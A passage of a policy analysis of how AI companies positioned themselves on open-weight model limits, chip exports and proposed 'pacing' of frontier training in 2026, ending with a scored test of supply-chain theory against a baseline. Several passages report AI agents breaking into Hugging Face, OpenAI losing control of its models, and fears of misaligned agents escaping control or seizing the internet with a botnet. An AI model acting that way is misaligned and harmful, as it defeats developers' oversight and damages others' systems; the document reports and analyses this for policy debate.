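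The economic argument left out the developers' fear of the government. In June the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried about the government dictating which models companies can offer. This seems to me a plausible commercial motive, because a government that can ban Moonshot's model for security reasons can also ban OpenAI's.

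### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He also accepted their targeted approach to distillation.

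Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights. He also fears cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that escape their developers' control. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier in these cases, because developers can't easily monitor them and can't withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

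He asked for three other measures: a stop to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The signatories concede that nobody can withdraw published weights, so that part of his safety argument is solid. His claim that open access may help attackers more than defenders is less certain. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years to deliver. He offers no measurements and says that testing should settle the question. The one government test of K3 published that week was fairly reassuring, because American and British evaluators found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

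Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global, and so would need China's agreement. If China refused, American developers would face the tests while anyone could still download the next Kimi model.

All three measures would also help Anthropic commercially. Chip limits hold back its Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation protects the model that Moonshot allegedly copied. Anthropic already tests its own models, whereas an open-weight developer might fail a compulsory test because users can remove the model's safeguards. If developers could not publish models that failed, compulsory testing would limit the most capable open weights. The export limits that Anthropic requested for some weights in 2025 could have a similar effect, because a model posted online is available in every country. Amodei's statement that Anthropic never sought a ban on all open-weight models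 can be true even if its proposals would stop some of them.

Other evidence counts in Anthropic's favour, and makes its refusal to sign a better guide to its beliefs than OpenAI's signature is to OpenAI's. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American developers from competition, and he argued against it while officials were still considering one. A company that mainly wanted protection could have kept quiet. He was writing after three days of criticism, but he could point to an essay from six months earlier that made the same arguments. Refusing to sign also hurt Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described a company at odds with developers, policymakers and partners as it prepared to sell shares, although Amodei did join AI employees in a separate letter on the pace of development the next day.

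### Nvidia's interest in openness

Nvidia benefits from almost every additional model that runs on its chips and, as in the earlier pricing example, from competition among model developers. Open weights also bring Nvidia customers who have fewer alternatives to its chips. Anthropic can use Google's and Amazon's accelerators, but a hospital or regional cloud company that downloads a model has no such chips to fall back on. Jensen Huang said in early 2026 that open models produced one in every four tokens.

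Nvidia also supports open developers directly. In March 2026 it started a coalition of eight AI companies to build open frontier models on its cloud service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*. The members included Mistral and Black Forest Labs, both among the first to sign the letter.

A ban on Chinese models would have helped Nvidia's own open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 47.7 on an index of model capability, below the 53.9 scored by Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6. Nvidia opposed the ban anyway, which suggests that it cares more about selling chips than about Nemotron's market share. Nvidia supports open models, which complement its chips, but it has not made the same case for opening its own CUDA software.

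Nvidia's safety argument still deserves an answer. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that develops open tools for defending software and AI agents. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, it urged regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that defenders need them. Hugging Face did need an open model that day. But closed-model developers could also meet that need by giving vetted defenders versions with fewer safeguards, so the incident is weaker evidence against limits on publishing the most dangerous models.

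Nvidia also wrote, correctly, that the risk of misuse is "not unique to open systems", but the developer of a closed model can cut off an attacker's access. The comparison with open-source software is also incomplete. When volunteers find a flaw in the software, users can install a corrected version, but an attacker who has downloaded a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

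More than 35 companies and organisations joined the alliance at its launch, and the number later passed 230. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the founders, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out. Members contribute tools as well as their names, so the absence of OpenAI and Google is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that signing the letter required little of them. Nvidia's published list of members also lacks Meta, whose commitment to the letter nobody doubted.

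### Which firms had moved since 2024

The government had already asked about open weights in February 2024, when NTIA (2024), the federal telecommunications agency, requested comments on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. It received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

OpenAI (2024) wrote in its comment that there were many paths to safe and beneficial AI and that progress relied on free-market competition. Its signing of the July 2026 letter was therefore less of a reversal than that month's warnings about China made it seem. OpenAI has long accepted open weights in general while objecting to particular uses.

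Meta and IBM had changed their public positions little, since both were already promoting open AI through the AI Alliance in 2024. Meta changed how it released models more than it changed its arguments, and by October 2026 it was keeping its best model closed.

The chipmakers' public record changed most. Nvidia, AMD and Intel stayed publicly silent on SB 1047 in 2024, but all three signed the 2026 letter. By then, open models had become a larger part of their market, and the threat came from the federal government instead of one state.

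### What Washington did

The White House left open models alone, at least for now. Its framework for reviewing frontier models, finished around the start of August, lets companies voluntarily submit closed models before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The New York Times reported that the administration dropped its plans for sanctions and a ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers after an industry outcry. The letter may not be the only reason, because President Xi Jinping was due to visit in September and industry officials expected no harsh measures before then.

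Attention then shifted to distillation, the issue on which the signatories and Amodei had disagreed least. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government still had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List by mid-October. Anthropic had meanwhile tried to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract by stopping users from editing their conversation history. Later in October, members of both parties proposed a bill directing a federal standards agency to write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

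In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely and had no domestic alternative that matched them on price and performance. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and penalizing illicit extraction. The first would suit Nvidia and the second would suit Anthropic, so both have more potential backers in the industry than a ban had in July.

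## The call to slow frontier AI development, 2026

Four days after the letter on open weights, employees of the leading developers published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The heads of several developers then went further, and by 30 November Dario Amodei wanted the government to have the power to stop companies like his from training a model. These requests are hard to explain by profit alone, because the rules would apply first to the firms that asked for them.

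### The employees' letter

The letter came out on 28 July. According to Willison, it had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the developer Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, also signed. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists Microsoft employees among the signatories.

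They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors and progress becomes too fast for people to understand or control. But they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause.

The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each earn 8 if both slow down and 6 if both race, after allowing for the chance of a disaster that would hurt them both. If only one slows down, it earns 3 and the other earns 10. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does (10 instead of 8, or 6 instead of 3), but both would gain from a law that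 made them slow down together.

So a developer that doesn't care about the public can still want to be bound by a rule, as long as it believes the disaster is possible and the rule also covers its competitors, a possibility the simple baseline leaves out.

The signatures are weaker evidence of independent judgement than those on the 2024 statement supporting SB 1047, whose signatories were often contradicting their employers. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the 2026 letter's wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress. Anthropic's staff risked little by signing a letter that their chief executive had signed too. The signatures from Meta and Microsoft staff are slightly stronger evidence, since neither company had led the campaign.

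The developers also had a practical reason to want an orderly process. OpenAI had paused some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face. The government had restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and had published few rules for either decision.

### The September essay and the reaction to it

Pachocki was already calling for restraint in early September. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him saying that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared industry safety standards were in place.

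In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing frontier AI development. He said that AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

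Amodei's plan had three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which Anthropic promised to do even if others did not. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its export controls on China. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Sceptics could cite this argument as evidence that the plan served developers' commercial interests.

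Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the developers signed a voluntary accord to police themselves at the White House on 29 September.

*AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) paraphrases Jensen Huang as having suggested that alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks doubles as a sales pitch. This is plausible for some warnings, since a developer warning that its model can break into almost anything is also advertising how capable the model is. It is a weaker explanation of OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its own models, which was poor advertising, and Amodei relied on that incident. Huang then rejected any new laws in his speech at Dreamforce.

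David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked the call. He argued that developers didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*) and said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, which helped start the debate (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coordination by Anthropic alone wouldn't explain why the chief scientist of its main competitor was making a similar appeal.

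Sacks was partly right about permission. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, though no law required it to. But a firm that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't, and competition law can make it risky for rivals to agree on limits.

Speaking out also hurt the AI chiefs politically. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. By late October lawmakers thought the AI chiefs were becoming what Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) called a "monumental political liability".

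### What Amodei proposed in November

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation. The first would require developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The third would require every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators.

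The fourth principle is a speed limit on self-improvement. Nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under the fifth, the government would block models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, pointed out that the power to block and the capability thresholds together come close to a licence to train.

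Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

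Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI could become relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only after proving their safeguards. Parekh noted that OpenAI named no government role and no means of enforcement. OpenAI was therefore offering much less than Anthropic, since a developer could abandon a voluntary limit as soon as it became expensive. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

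Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses were adopting.

| Layer or group | Firm or person | Public position on slowing or regulating the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Opposes new laws |
| Chips | AMD | No public stance found |
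| Cloud | Microsoft | Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says "there is no path forward without regulation" |
| Cloud | Amazon | No public stance found |
| Closed models | Anthropic | Wants binding law |
| Closed models | OpenAI | Wants shared limits, with no enforcer named |
| Closed models | Google | Hassabis backs pacing in general and a global pact |
| Closed models | Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Backed the direction of the September call |
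| Open-weight models | Meta | No company stance found, but its chief scientist signed the July letter |
| Applications | Salesforce, ServiceNow, Notion, Perplexity | No public stance found |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz | No public stance found on the November plan |

Suleyman runs the part of Microsoft that develops models, so his remark isn't good evidence of what the company's cloud business wants. He also didn't endorse a specific delay or training limit. Salesforce didn't take a position by giving both Amodei and Huang a stage at its conference.

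### Who would gain and who would lose

Sacks's argument about fixed costs applies best to the risk assessments, tests and evaluators. But such costs help large firms only if they keep competitors out, and at the frontier they probably wouldn't. If complying cost Anthropic $50 million a year, that would be about a quarter of 1% of what it spends on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, so a start-up that could afford to compete at this level could also afford to comply.

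Amodei's text is about frontier models and the companies that make them, so the small custom models Sacks mentioned would be harmed only if Congress defined "frontier" very broadly. Sacks may still be right to worry that the definition could grow, since safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and alter.

The power to block models is a bigger threat to the leading developer, because it will usually be the first to reach a new level of capability. Without that power, though, Anthropic still might not be free to sell its models, since the government has already taken them off the market once. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Open-weight developers would have more trouble meeting a standard that depends on safeguards their users can remove.

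The wait is the hardest provision to assess. Suppose a developer's researchers do 2 units of work a day with their current model and could do 2.5 with a new one. During a 75-day wait they do 150 units, which would take 60 days with the new model, so the wait delays them by 15 days for each generation of models.

A foreign competitor that is 90 days behind and doesn't wait would, all else equal, gain 15 days per generation and catch up after six generations. If both developers wait, both lose 15 days per generation and the gap stays at 90 days. So a leader has good reason to oppose a wait that only its own country enforces, but much less reason to oppose one that covers everybody.

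The example probably overstates how quickly a Chinese developer would catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei's support for export controls serves a similar purpose. His essay backs the Match, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

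Among domestic developers, the effect of a mandatory wait depends largely on which models it covers. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's own 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law used a similar test, a developer whose new model merely matched the leader's might not have to wait. The rule would then shrink the leader's lead and help the developers just behind it, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleges. If every large developer had to wait after each new model, the leader would keep its place.

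| Provision | Leading closed-model developer | Closed-model developers just behind | Open-weight developers | Chip and cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, testing and evaluators | Small cost | Small cost, or more if they have to catch up | Larger cost if tests cover altered copies | Little effect |
| Power to block a model | Faces it first | Face it later | Hard to satisfy | Lose the computing that model would have used |
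| Wait for every developer | Keeps its lead | Stay behind | Wait too, if at the frontier | Some orders come later |
| Wait only for models that advance the frontier | Loses part of its lead | Gain | Gain, unless they reach the frontier first | Some orders from the leader come later |
| Cap on computing for research | Slower progress | Slower progress | Slower progress, if covered | Direct loss of sales |

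The wait would apply to research, so a developer could sell its new model from the first day and lose no revenue from it. Application firms would have to wait only for the next model.

Chip companies would also lose less from a slowdown than the talk of one suggests. Developers could keep their processors busy serving customers and doing research with older models. If every data-centre order at Nvidia slipped by 15 days, about $18 billion of sales would be delayed, based on its latest quarter. Few orders depend so directly on when a developer can use its newest model, so the amount delayed would probably be much smaller.

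A cap on computing would be worse for Nvidia than capability thresholds because, as Parekh noted, only a cap would directly hit demand for chips. In September Amodei considered limiting the computing that developers use to improve their models, but in November he preferred thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. His reason is sensible, and the choice also suits Anthropic, which has promised to buy a lot of computing. Lifland would rather have caps, since officials and developers will argue endlessly over whether a given model is safe enough.

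### How much the wait would slow things down

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates are not independent, because both use a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

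In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his proposed wait would add a few months, unless the agency made it much longer. It would therefore be less of a sacrifice for the developers than it sounds, and would do little to shut out competitors.

### Self-interest and sincerity

It is reasonable to be suspicious of Anthropic's timing. Scientific American reported that the company first called in June for a coordinated way to pause AI development, days after confidentially filing to sell shares and not long after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. According to Karpf, when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market.

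If Anthropic had mainly wanted publicity for its share offering, we would expect it to lose interest afterwards, but Amodei asked for more in the essay he published after the listing. This isn't conclusive, since a listed company still cares about its share price, and the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay appeared, having fallen below the offer price the week before. But one morning's trading is very weak evidence, and telling investors that the next model will be late is an unlikely way to raise a share price.

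Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed, so he almost certainly didn't invent his concern to sell a product. His early concern doesn't show whether he would favour the same rules if his company were in third place. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That may well be true, but he also changed his mind while his company was ahead.

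Amodei's position on liability and state laws is better evidence of sincerity, because he asks for less protection than economic theory predicted. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a federal law pre-empt state laws only on the safety functions it covered. By November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas, and said that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. It is hard to see how either request benefits Anthropic commercially.

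In October, someone had leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A draft that a company doesn't expect the public to read is usually a better guide to its priorities than an essay by its chief executive. The advocates may have misjudged the draft, or Anthropic may have made a mistake. Either way, Amodei wrote his November principles after weeks of criticism from the people whose support he most needed.

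Anthropic has made real but mostly small sacrifices. Lifland estimates that pausing training for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, which may have cost it much more, because unreleased models earn nothing from customers.

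Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants for the industry. A company using safety as a slogan would behave this way, but so would one that sincerely feared falling behind while its competitors continued development.

The exchange of data between OpenAI and Anthropic is more credible, because developers rarely share such data and competitors can learn from it. In November Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and suggested that developers use it to set common limits. On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not account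 for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Discussions of common limits between two market leaders might raise concerns under competition law.

Better evidence should arrive soon. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January. If it does so while OpenAI and Google press ahead, the self-interested explanation will look much weaker. The revised bill will also provide evidence, especially whether it keeps full liability and whether the wait falls mainly on the leading firm. If Anthropic lost its lead and then asked for a wait that bound only the leading firm, we would have much less reason to trust Anthropic.

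Huang's company, Nvidia, has an obvious interest in opposing the export bills that Amodei supports and any cap on computing. That interest doesn't fully explain why Huang has rejected new laws altogether, since Nvidia would lose little from embedded evaluators or a short wait. He may sincerely think the danger is exaggerated, or he may expect mild rules to lead to ones that do reduce chip sales.

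## How well the predictions held across the six cases

Nine large companies took 34 public positions in the six policy fights, counting one rule from each fight. Economic theory, which predicts a firm's position from its layer of the supply chain, correctly predicted 24 of them, and the simple baseline correctly predicted 14. A cruder rule, that any company that speaks up will ask for less regulation, would have correctly predicted 25.

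### How the scoring works

The nine companies left the fullest records. Meta is the only open-weight developer among them, and ServiceNow is the only application firm. xAI is left out because most of its record consists of Elon Musk's own remarks, and Mistral because it took little part in the American disputes.

The six cases are the final version of SB 1047, the EU's duties on general-purpose models, the 2025 proposals to override state AI laws, limits on chip sales to China, limits on open-weight models in July 2026, and the training limits that developers discussed that autumn. OpenAI changed its position on chip sales more than once, so the table shows its latest one.

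Both accounts classify each company by its main layer. "None" means no public stance. A hit is a correctly predicted position, and a quiet hit is a correct prediction that the company would say nothing. A miss means the company took a different position from the one predicted, or took a position when the account predicted none. A silence means the account predicted a position but the company took none.

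Where the theory predicted "support if amended", the prediction counts as correct only if the firm asked for the change the theory named, such as a federal standard in place of state laws or training limits that also cover competitors. The GAIN AI Act already contained the exemption the theory expected cloud companies to want, so their unconditional support for it also counts as correct.

| Firm | Rule | Theory predicted | Baseline predicted | Recorded | Source type | Theory | Baseline |
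|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | SB 1047 | Oppose | None | None | — | Silence | Quiet hit |
| Nvidia | EU model duties | None | None | None | — | Quiet hit | Quiet hit |
| Nvidia | Pre-emption | Support | None | Support | Remarks | Hit | Miss |
| Nvidia | Chip exports | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Press report | Hit | Hit |
| Nvidia | Open weights | Oppose | None | Oppose | Letter | Hit | Miss |
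| Nvidia | Training limits | Oppose | None | Oppose | Speech | Hit | Miss |
| AMD | SB 1047 | Oppose | None | None | — | Silence | Quiet hit |
| AMD | EU model duties | None | None | None | — | Quiet hit | Quiet hit |
| AMD | Pre-emption | Support | None | None | — | Silence | Quiet hit |
| AMD | Chip exports | Oppose | Oppose | None | — | Silence | Silence |
| AMD | Open weights | Oppose | None | Oppose | Letter | Hit | Miss |
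| AMD | Training limits | Oppose | None | None | — | Silence | Quiet hit |
| Amazon | SB 1047 | Oppose | Oppose | None | — | Silence | Silence |
| Amazon | EU model duties | None | None | None | — | Quiet hit | Quiet hit |
| Amazon | Pre-emption | Support | Support | Support | Comment | Hit | Hit |
| Amazon | Chip exports | Support if amended | None | Support | Press report | Hit | Miss |
| Amazon | Open weights | Oppose | None | Oppose | Letter | Hit | Miss |
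| Amazon | Training limits | Oppose | None | None | — | Silence | Quiet hit |
| Microsoft | SB 1047 | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Letter | Hit | Hit |
| Microsoft | EU model duties | None | None | Oppose | Press report | Miss | Miss |
| Microsoft | Pre-emption | Support | Support | Support | Press report | Hit | Hit |
| Microsoft | Chip exports | Support if amended | None | Support | Press report | Hit | Miss |
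| Microsoft | Open weights | Oppose | None | Oppose | Letter | Hit | Miss |
| Microsoft | Training limits | Oppose | None | None | — | Silence | Quiet hit |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Support if amended | Oppose | Support if amended | Letter | Hit | Miss |
| Anthropic | EU model duties | Support | Oppose | None | — | Silence | Silence |
| Anthropic | Pre-emption | Support if amended | Support | Support if amended | Essay | Hit | Miss |
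| Anthropic | Chip exports | Support | None | Support | Comment | Hit | Miss |
| Anthropic | Open weights | Support | None | Oppose | Essay | Miss | Miss |
| Anthropic | Training limits | Support if amended | Oppose | Support if amended | Essay | Hit | Miss |
| Google | SB 1047 | Support if amended | Oppose | Oppose | Letter | Miss | Hit |
| Google | EU model duties | Support | Oppose | Oppose | Press report | Miss | Hit |
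| Google | Pre-emption | Support if amended | Support | Support | Comment | Miss | Hit |
| Google | Chip exports | Support | None | None | — | Silence | Quiet hit |
| Google | Open weights | Support | None | Oppose | Letter | Miss | Miss |
| Google | Training limits | Support if amended | Oppose | Support if amended | Remarks | Hit | Miss |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Support if amended | Oppose | Oppose | Letter | Miss | Hit |
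| OpenAI | EU model duties | Support | Oppose | Oppose | Press report | Miss | Hit |
| OpenAI | Pre-emption | Support if amended | Support | Support | Comment | Miss | Hit |
| OpenAI | Chip exports | Support | None | Support | Press report | Hit | Miss |
| OpenAI | Open weights | Support | None | Oppose | Letter | Miss | Miss |
| OpenAI | Training limits | Support if amended | Oppose | Support if amended | Essay | Hit | Miss |
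| Meta | SB 1047 | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Letter | Hit | Hit |
| Meta | EU model duties | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Press report | Hit | Hit |
| Meta | Pre-emption | Support | Support | Support | Comment | Hit | Hit |
| Meta | Chip exports | Support | None | None | — | Silence | Quiet hit |
| Meta | Open weights | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Letter | Hit | Hit |
| Meta | Training limits | Unclear | Oppose | None | — | Unclear | Silence |
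| ServiceNow | SB 1047 | Unclear | None | None | — | Unclear | Quiet hit |
| ServiceNow | EU model duties | Support | None | None | — | Silence | Quiet hit |
| ServiceNow | Pre-emption | Support | Support | None | — | Silence | Silence |
| ServiceNow | Chip exports | None | None | None | — | Quiet hit | Quiet hit |
| ServiceNow | Open weights | Oppose | None | Oppose | Letter | Hit | Miss |
| ServiceNow | Training limits | None | None | None | — | Quiet hit | Quiet hit |

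The theory makes no clear prediction about ServiceNow's stance on SB 1047, because it implies that application firms would like the bill's duties but dislike its threat to open models. It also makes no clear prediction about Meta's stance on training limits, because by then Meta was keeping its best model closed.

### The score by layer and by rule

| Layer | Hits | Quiet hits | Misses | Silences | Unclear |
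|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Cloud | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Closed models | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Open-weight models | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Applications | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| All, theory | 24 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 2 |
| All, baseline | 14 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

When a company took a position, the theory predicted it correctly 24 of 34 times (71%), compared with 14 (41%) for the baseline. The baseline did much better when a company said nothing, because it predicts silence from any firm that a rule doesn't bind. Excluding the two unclear rows, the theory was right in 29 of 52 rows (24 positions and 5 silences) and the baseline in 28 (14 of each). The theory is therefore fairly good at predicting which side a company will take if it speaks, but poor at predicting whether it will speak.

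Nine of the theory's ten misses are in the closed-model developer layer. The theory got 7 of 16 positions right there and the baseline got 6, so neither was much use. Across the other layers, the theory got 17 of 18 right and the baseline got 8.

Most of the 17 were easy to predict, so that result isn't impressive. The theory predicts that chip, cloud and open-weight companies will oppose most rules, but anyone who thinks companies dislike regulation would predict the same. The last column of the table below shows how well that cruder guess did, counting support for pre-emption as a request for less regulation.

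| Rule | Positions taken | Theory right | Baseline right | "Less regulation" right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| EU model duties | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pre-emption | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Chip exports | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Open weights | 9 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Training limits | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 34 | 24 | 14 | 25 |

The theory is most useful on chip exports and training limits, where it correctly predicted all nine positions, while the simpler assumption that every company opposes regulation correctly predicted only two. On the other four rules, the simpler assumption was more accurate than the theory.

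The baseline scores poorly on open weights partly because of which firms count as bound. If cloud and application firms count as bound by a ban on Chinese models, the baseline's total rises from 14 to 17. Also counting Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, because each publishes some open-weight models, raises it to 20.

### Why the sample is weaker than it looks

Only the theory was right on 16 of the 34 positions, and only the baseline was right on 6. If these 22 positions were independent tests, coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time, which many researchers would treat as borderline evidence.

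A company's positions on different bills aren't independent, because a company that opposed one safety bill will probably oppose the next. If each company is counted once, the theory did better than the baseline for six companies, the baseline did better for Google and OpenAI, and they tied for Meta. Leaving out the tie, eight fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to two about 29% of the time.

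The scores also depend on which cases were chosen. All six were contested enough to make news, so they leave out rules that companies quietly accepted. Replacing SB 1047 with the milder SB 53, on which only Anthropic among the nine companies took a clear stance in its own name, would give the theory 22 out of 30 and the baseline 10.

The predictions are also easy to interpret selectively, especially since they were derived after most of the events. OpenAI's 2025 request for pre-emption counts as a miss because the company offered only voluntary testing in return. A more lenient scorer could treat that offer as a kind of federal standard and count Google's position as a hit too, which would raise the theory's total to 26. A stricter scorer could lower it to 22 by not counting OpenAI's and Google's support for training limits, because neither company endorsed a binding law.

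Even the recorded positions are open to dispute. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists OpenAI as a supporter of SB 1047, although OpenAI had written to the bill's author to oppose it. The Future of Life Institute codes OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, but it also quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged California not to add requirements of its own, which another coder could reasonably count as opposition.

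Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund, spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, largely because he pushed for a stronger RAISE Act, and then supported the weaker final version, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

No published study appears to compare AI companies' positions on regulation by supply chain layer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets related to AI and analysed the 2,664 most substantial. It found that business commenters cited less evidence than others in comments of the same length, but it didn't measure what commenters wanted, and it put all businesses in one category. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tracks positions on named laws, but only for nine model developers.

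### Companies in the same layer

Companies in the same layer agreed with each other about as often as companies in different layers, though they should have agreed more often if layer determined their positions. Among pairs of companies that both took a position on the same rule, those in the same layer agreed in 14 of 18 cases (78%), and those in different layers agreed in 58 of 71 (82%). Without the open-weights fight, in which all nine companies took the same side, the figures are 69% and 68%.

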